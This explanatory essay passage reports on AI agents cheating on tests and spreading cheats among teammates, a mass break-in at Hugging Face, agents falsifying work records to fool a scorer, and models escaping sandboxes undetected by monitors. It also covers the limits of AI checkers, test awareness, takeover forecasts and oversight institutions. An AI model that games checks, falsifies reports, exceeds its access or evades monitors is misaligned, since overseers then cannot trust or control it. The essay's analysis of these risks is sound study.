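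Most such tests examine one agent at a time, although companies increasingly have agents work in teams. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads among them. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program could not pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to fit the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

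| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Its own task only | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by another AI | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so nearly all the agents in the last row saw a cheat that the system had rejected. Rejection reduced cheating, but these agents still cheated several times as often as agents working alone. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be true: agents treat the label "accepted" as permission, and the record shows them a method that passes when every honest method fails.

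The habit of cheating carried over to new tasks, but mainly within one conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, against 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. Starting fresh agents often would therefore be an easy precaution.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on one problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Contagion from the planted cheater can't explain all of this, because it had only six neighbours, far fewer than 11 percent of a network. Some agents cheated before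 any neighbour had, perhaps because they had seen honest neighbours fail. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

About four fifths of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, so these rates shouldn't be applied to AI in general. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test all 84 times. But it cheated in 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), so a model that never cheats in one setting may still cheat in another.

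Honest agents could help if they spoke up in time. When a team's record showed one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But a warning did little once the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82 percent of agents still cheated, compared with 20 percent when the same cheat had no label.

AI systems can also game the checking of mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind study in which an agent found a gap in the program that graded formal proofs. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, so other agents looking there for good technique found fraudulent proofs. The agents soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Lean, the proof assistant, could guarantee a proof only if nobody tampered with what the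 theorem meant.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI.

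Many of the agents were given impossible tasks by mistake, so honest work could not succeed, as in Vaid's experiments. METR concludes that the agents broke in mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, not to steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. Even so, when the attack began, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on their message board quickly joined in.

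The agents were also responding to oversight that did not exist, whereas an ordinary program doesn't change what it logs because it expects someone to read it. They had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI had no such check. At least 20 percent of the agents METR examined showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7 percent falsified small parts of them.

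The agents that joined were not typical. Most agents in the test never used the message board, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Such agents may have been easy to recruit. Vaid's experiments are better evidence that cheating spreads, because the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat, though the Hugging Face incident better shows how much damage a group of agents can do once it has formed.

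### Defences that assume an adversary

Security engineers would find much of this familiar. Banks have always had to assume that some customers and staff will look for gaps in the rules and behave well while an auditor is watching. So a bank limits how much money each cashier can reach, has two people open the vault, keeps records that cashiers can't alter and sends auditors unannounced, rather than trying to prove that every cashier is honest.

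Computer security works similarly. Since the nineteenth century, designers of secret codes have assumed that the enemy knows how the code works and lacks only the key. Companies give programs only the access they need and pay outsiders to try to break in. AISI (2026) applied the same principle after the Mythos 5 incident, concluding that test environments must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves.

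Overseers of AI also have advantages that banks lack. They can record everything an agent does, put a thousand copies of it in the same situation, and replace it with an earlier version. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, as it stood before the Hugging Face break-in, listed 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in any of its cases had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and METR thought routine monitoring could have caught them all.

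Some measures are improving quickly. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for running programs safely), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. For a compiler, removing more than nine tenths of the bugs between versions would be excellent progress. Gray Swan's results also suggest that developers can reduce cheating, since two models from the same company scored 8.0 and 62.8 percent.

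The difficulty is that Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share w of runs, behaves badly in a share t of those, and behaves badly in a share u of the others. The measured rate of bad behaviour is

m = wt + (1 − w)u

If a model is less likely to suspect a test during real work than during an actual test, the overseer mostly wants to know how often it misbehaves when it doesn't suspect one. The overall rate of misbehavior in tests gives only an upper limit, which is that rate divided by the share of tests the model doesn't suspect. If the model misbehaves in 3.1 percent of tests and suspects half of them, it misbehaves in at most 6.2 percent of the tests it doesn't suspect. If it suspects 96 percent of them, the limit rises to 77.5 percent.

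That last figure is a limit, not an estimate. The 3.1 and 96 percent come from different tests, and a model would reach the limit only if it behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious and terribly otherwise. Better training may well explain most of the improvement, but the test alone can't show whether it does. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI, which both have close access to the models, disagree about whether newer models did better in the recreated incident because of training or because they recognised the test.

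Monitoring agents during real work is the nearest equivalent to the road measurements that exposed Volkswagen. It avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it may detect bad behaviour only after the harm has begun. Security engineers can usually keep an attacker out of a system, but a company has to give a programming agent access to its code. The agent is therefore more like an employee, and the company may be running ten thousand copies of it.

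### AI watching AI

A company would struggle to employ enough people to watch ten thousand agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had gained access to real systems. A simple scan selected 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed almost 77 years to review them at one minute each.

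The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. That is somewhat reassuring, but four known cases are a small test, and finding them doesn't show whether Claude consistently overlooks some other kind of incident. An earlier, smaller search, also by AI, had missed a set of transcripts that contained one of the four.

Adding a second checker helps only if it notices different things. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of harmful actions, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If they share every blind spot, they still miss 10 percent together. In general, if each misses a share m and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

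m² + r × m(1 − m)

| Correlation between two checkers that each miss 10% | Missed by both | Missed out of 1,000 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

People and ordinary programs share blind spots too. CrowdStrike's checking program, for example, was built on the same false assumption about its file that everyone else had made. But language models learn from much the same text by similar methods, and a company may use one model both to do the work and to check it. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made highly similar errors even when they came from different companies. Answering test questions is a different job from watching an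 agent, so these results don't give a value for r, but they suggest it is unlikely to be zero.

METR's investigators had to rely heavily on what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". They searched about 1,300 transcripts using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the test they were investigating. The search found 96 transcripts with falsified records but missed several others, including that of the agent that had started the message board. These misses show that an AI checker can miss an important case in a major investigation. They don't prove that the checker shared a blind spot with the agents it was checking, since METR attributes them mainly to the complexity of the activity.

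Even the 1 percent figure for independent checkers assumes that an agent doesn't choose its harmful actions according to what the checkers can detect. An agent that learned what both checkers miss could get past them every time. This is why security engineers prefer to combine different kinds of defence, such as a model from another company, a fixed limit on what the agent can reach, and a person who examines a random sample. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by planting opportunities to cheat that an ordinary program can detect if an agent takes them. The method measures only the kinds of cheating that somebody thought to plant.

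### From test results to stronger systems

AISI has tested whether AI agents can escape simulated sandboxes without a monitor detecting them. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45 percent of its attempts when the monitor could see its actions but not its reasoning. Earlier models had managed less than 15 percent. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

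These results show what models can do in a simulation. 凤凰网科技 notes that researchers had asked the models to try to get out, so the results don't show how often an agent would try unprompted. The Hugging Face agents did act unprompted, but in METR's examples their plans to falsify records were always meant to fool the automatic scorer, never people. The agents often wrote those plans out plainly in their reasoning, so anyone reading it at the time could have stopped them.

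Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, is concerned that a stronger system, capable of deception and aware of tests, could appear harmless in every evaluation and behave differently in use. This is an inference, as no test has shown a model keeping up this pretence over months of real work. However, a model that could do so would be the hardest to catch in a test. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misaligned behaviour in its models from "very low" to "low", because of the incidents in security tests.

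How far the inference holds depends partly on whether models keep writing their reasoning where a monitor can read it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the previous limit was about six minutes. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against actions that are hard to hide or need long reasoning, but the more a model can do without writing anything down, the fewer actions require long written reasoning.

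## Is there time for institutions to catch up with AI?

People have coped with growing complexity partly because early failures were usually small and partly because repairs kept pace with that growth. Whether repairs can keep pace with AI depends on how long people take to develop a working remedy for a known problem and how much AI changes in the meantime.

### How long repairs took

| Problem | From first warning to remedy | From serious trouble to remedy |
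|---|---|---|
| Congestion collapse | About 4 years (1984 to 1988) | About 2 years (from October 1986) |
| Internet worms | Unclear | Weeks for the first response team, about 2 years for teams to coordinate |
| Two-digit years | 28 years (1971 to 1999) | About 4 years from widespread concern |
| PHP's memory-limit flaw | About 2 years (2024 to October 2026) | 71 days from the first reported attack method |

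Warnings alone rarely brought a quick repair. Nagle had caused a congestion collapse on a real network and published an explanation, but the internet had no general remedy until almost two years after its own first collapse. Visible failures and fixed deadlines worked much better. The table also makes the record look better than it was, because it includes only problems that people eventually fixed.

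### Eight months of hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and the model failed another test on a simulated industrial control system. A later version of the model completed the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

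AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had broken into it in every completed run, without human help. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that experts had spent five months building the test. AISI had expected it to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

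A real company would be harder to attack than AISI's test network, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

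AISI also estimates how long a security task models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long human experts would need. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the length doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

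2^(t/d)

Over the two years between the first congestion collapse and its repair, that comes to a factor of 8 at the slower rate and about 34 at the faster one. Nobody knows whether either rate will last. A long delay matters less if the remedy keeps working as the system grows. Computers still send data more slowly when the internet is congested, much as Jacobson proposed. But a safeguard that works against today's AI models may fail against models that can plan much longer attacks.

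Some safeguards are improving quickly too. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden hacking help, the refusal rate rose from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5 percent for Astra. Someone who made ten independent attempts against Astra would still have a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting through at least once. OpenAI makes repeated attempts harder by monitoring accounts and applying stricter limits to those it considers risky.

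Defenders can use the same abilities. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes weekly sessions in which British officials used AI to look for flaws in the government's public code. Finding flaws faster helps only if people can also repair them faster, which PHP's developers have struggled to do.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect more time

Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be more time than the test results suggest. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they present "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they don't mean that AI will have little effect.

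Narayanan and Kapoor separate what AI can do from what people do with it. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, some people start using the products, and organisations then slowly change how they work. Narayanan's slides on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay use programming as an example. The language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals making simple apps are the early users. A model can improve in weeks, but a hospital that wants to use it may need new procedures, training and legal advice. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's largest effects to take decades, as those of electric motors in factories did.

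Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary safeguards would have time to work. In their view, an AI system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone let it make consequential decisions, so dangerous faults should show up early. They favor policies that help society withstand many kinds of failure, rather than drastic restrictions on who can develop AI.

In a September 2025 guide to their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. That November they published a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do almost any mental work, but that strong AGI developed and deployed soon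 would not be normal. They also agreed that it would be bad if AI research sped up rapidly in secret. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether strong AGI is coming soon.

Critics object that slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. A hospital that has never bought an AI product can still be attacked by someone who has one. The Hugging Face break-in is also a problem for the argument about proving reliability first, because the agents did the damage during a test, before any customer had trusted them with important work. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that better isolation, an ordinary safeguard, would have prevented it. That is true of this break-in, but it means safeguards have to be ready while a model is still in development, and slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't allow more time to prepare them.

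### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies can also adopt their own models almost immediately. If AI speeds up AI research, it could become much more capable while most other organizations are still deciding how to use the previous version.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of how much AI development has sped up. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. At 1.9 times the old pace, an institution that takes two years to fix a problem faces as much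 progress in that time as nearly four years used to bring.

There are good reasons for caution. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

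The acceleration could have causes other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But these models appeared in late 2024, and METR's comparison period already includes about a year of them, so they don't easily explain a further acceleration after October 2025.

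Faster programming doesn't speed up research by the same factor, either. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, notes that other work can become a strict bottleneck. If half of a project is programming and AI makes that half eight times as fast, the whole project is only 1.8 times as fast. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. But in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

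Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI largely by itself, less than a year away. Like Nielsen's forecast of 200 million websites, this extrapolation has the weakness of assuming that exponential growth will continue. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that they found one because they hoped to.

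### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI from people's ratings, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that he called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

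Paul Christiano put the risk of AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. These figures are compatible because an AI system able to take over might not do so.

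*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's argument that models trained for high scores are learning to game the grading. The evidence of cheating supports this, but cheating on a test falls far short of defeating a government, and the probabilities are Christiano's own judgement. He had recently joined OpenAI's board, so he was not promoting a rival's product, but that doesn't make his numbers more precise.

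His forecast is clearer than most of the old ones because it describes an event and gives a time period. It also applies only if AI develops rapidly. If governments slow AI down and no takeover happens, people will probably argue about whether the danger was real, as they still do about Y2K.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside researchers were already testing some AI models shortly before release. After the Hugging Face break-in, companies began letting these researchers work on site and examine models during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

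On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

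OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked at OpenAI for four months and had the right to explain publicly how OpenAI limited the team's work.

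Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce staff six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. The limit on publishing leaves a serious gap in public oversight, since a company may use its strongest models internally long before it releases them.

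OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

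Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because the evaluator METR has too few staff and has social ties to the companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR holds. Bank supervisors can legally force a bank to change what it does, while METR can mainly publish and persuade. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks.

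METR has criticised Anthropic, though. In May METR (2026) found that a risk report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey was weak. In November METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings suggest that METR's judgement is reasonably independent, but nothing obliges Anthropic to act on it.

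### Three state laws

American states have begun to add legal duties for large developers of the most advanced AI models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main ones.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
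| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits starting in 2028 |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. Bad publicity may well be a stronger deterrent.

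None of these duties requires a regulator to approve a model before its release, whereas an airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified it. But regulators couldn't simply apply aviation's software standard to AI, because a language model has no lines of code to match to its requirements.

Drug regulation is a closer comparison, since regulators often approve medicines whose workings nobody fully understands. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Legislators can move quickly after a disaster, but they had not acted before this one. Drug trials take years, while AI companies now release new models every few months. AI models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which a patient's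 body does not do.

The laws may also arrive late. If the length of security tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about sevenfold between December 2026 and January 2028, when Illinois's audits will just be starting.

### Useful warnings or failing repairs?

The 2026 incidents resemble useful early failures in some ways. AISI reported no harm from Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into a real project, and the Hugging Face break-in was serious but recoverable. Investigators published an account of the break-in within about a month, and evaluators began getting deeper access within about three months. That is faster than the response to congestion collapse, but slower than the creation of the first computer emergency team.

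A run of small failures doesn't guarantee much time before a large one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one incident in 20 is severe. On average, 19 milder incidents would come before the first severe one. At five incidents a year, people would have about four years to learn from the milder ones, but at 40 a year they would have only about six months. As companies run more agents, a similar number of warnings could arrive in much less time.

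People can also misread a small failure or fix only its visible part. Better isolation would stop agents from reaching Hugging Face, but it wouldn't correct whatever in their training led them to try to find out how OpenAI scored the test. An incident is most useful when it leads people to the cause, as Berkeley's slow connection led Jacobson and Karels to faults in how computers sent data.

So far, there is better evidence of how large failures are than of how quickly they are repaired. Developers have greatly reduced some kinds of bad behaviour, but AISI took longer to build its hardest test than models' abilities were taking to double, by its own estimate. Repeated failures of a kind that developers thought they had fixed would be stronger evidence that repair is falling behind. The two best-known incidents can't show whether this is happening, because both occurred in July 2026, too close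 together for anyone to apply the lessons of one before the other.
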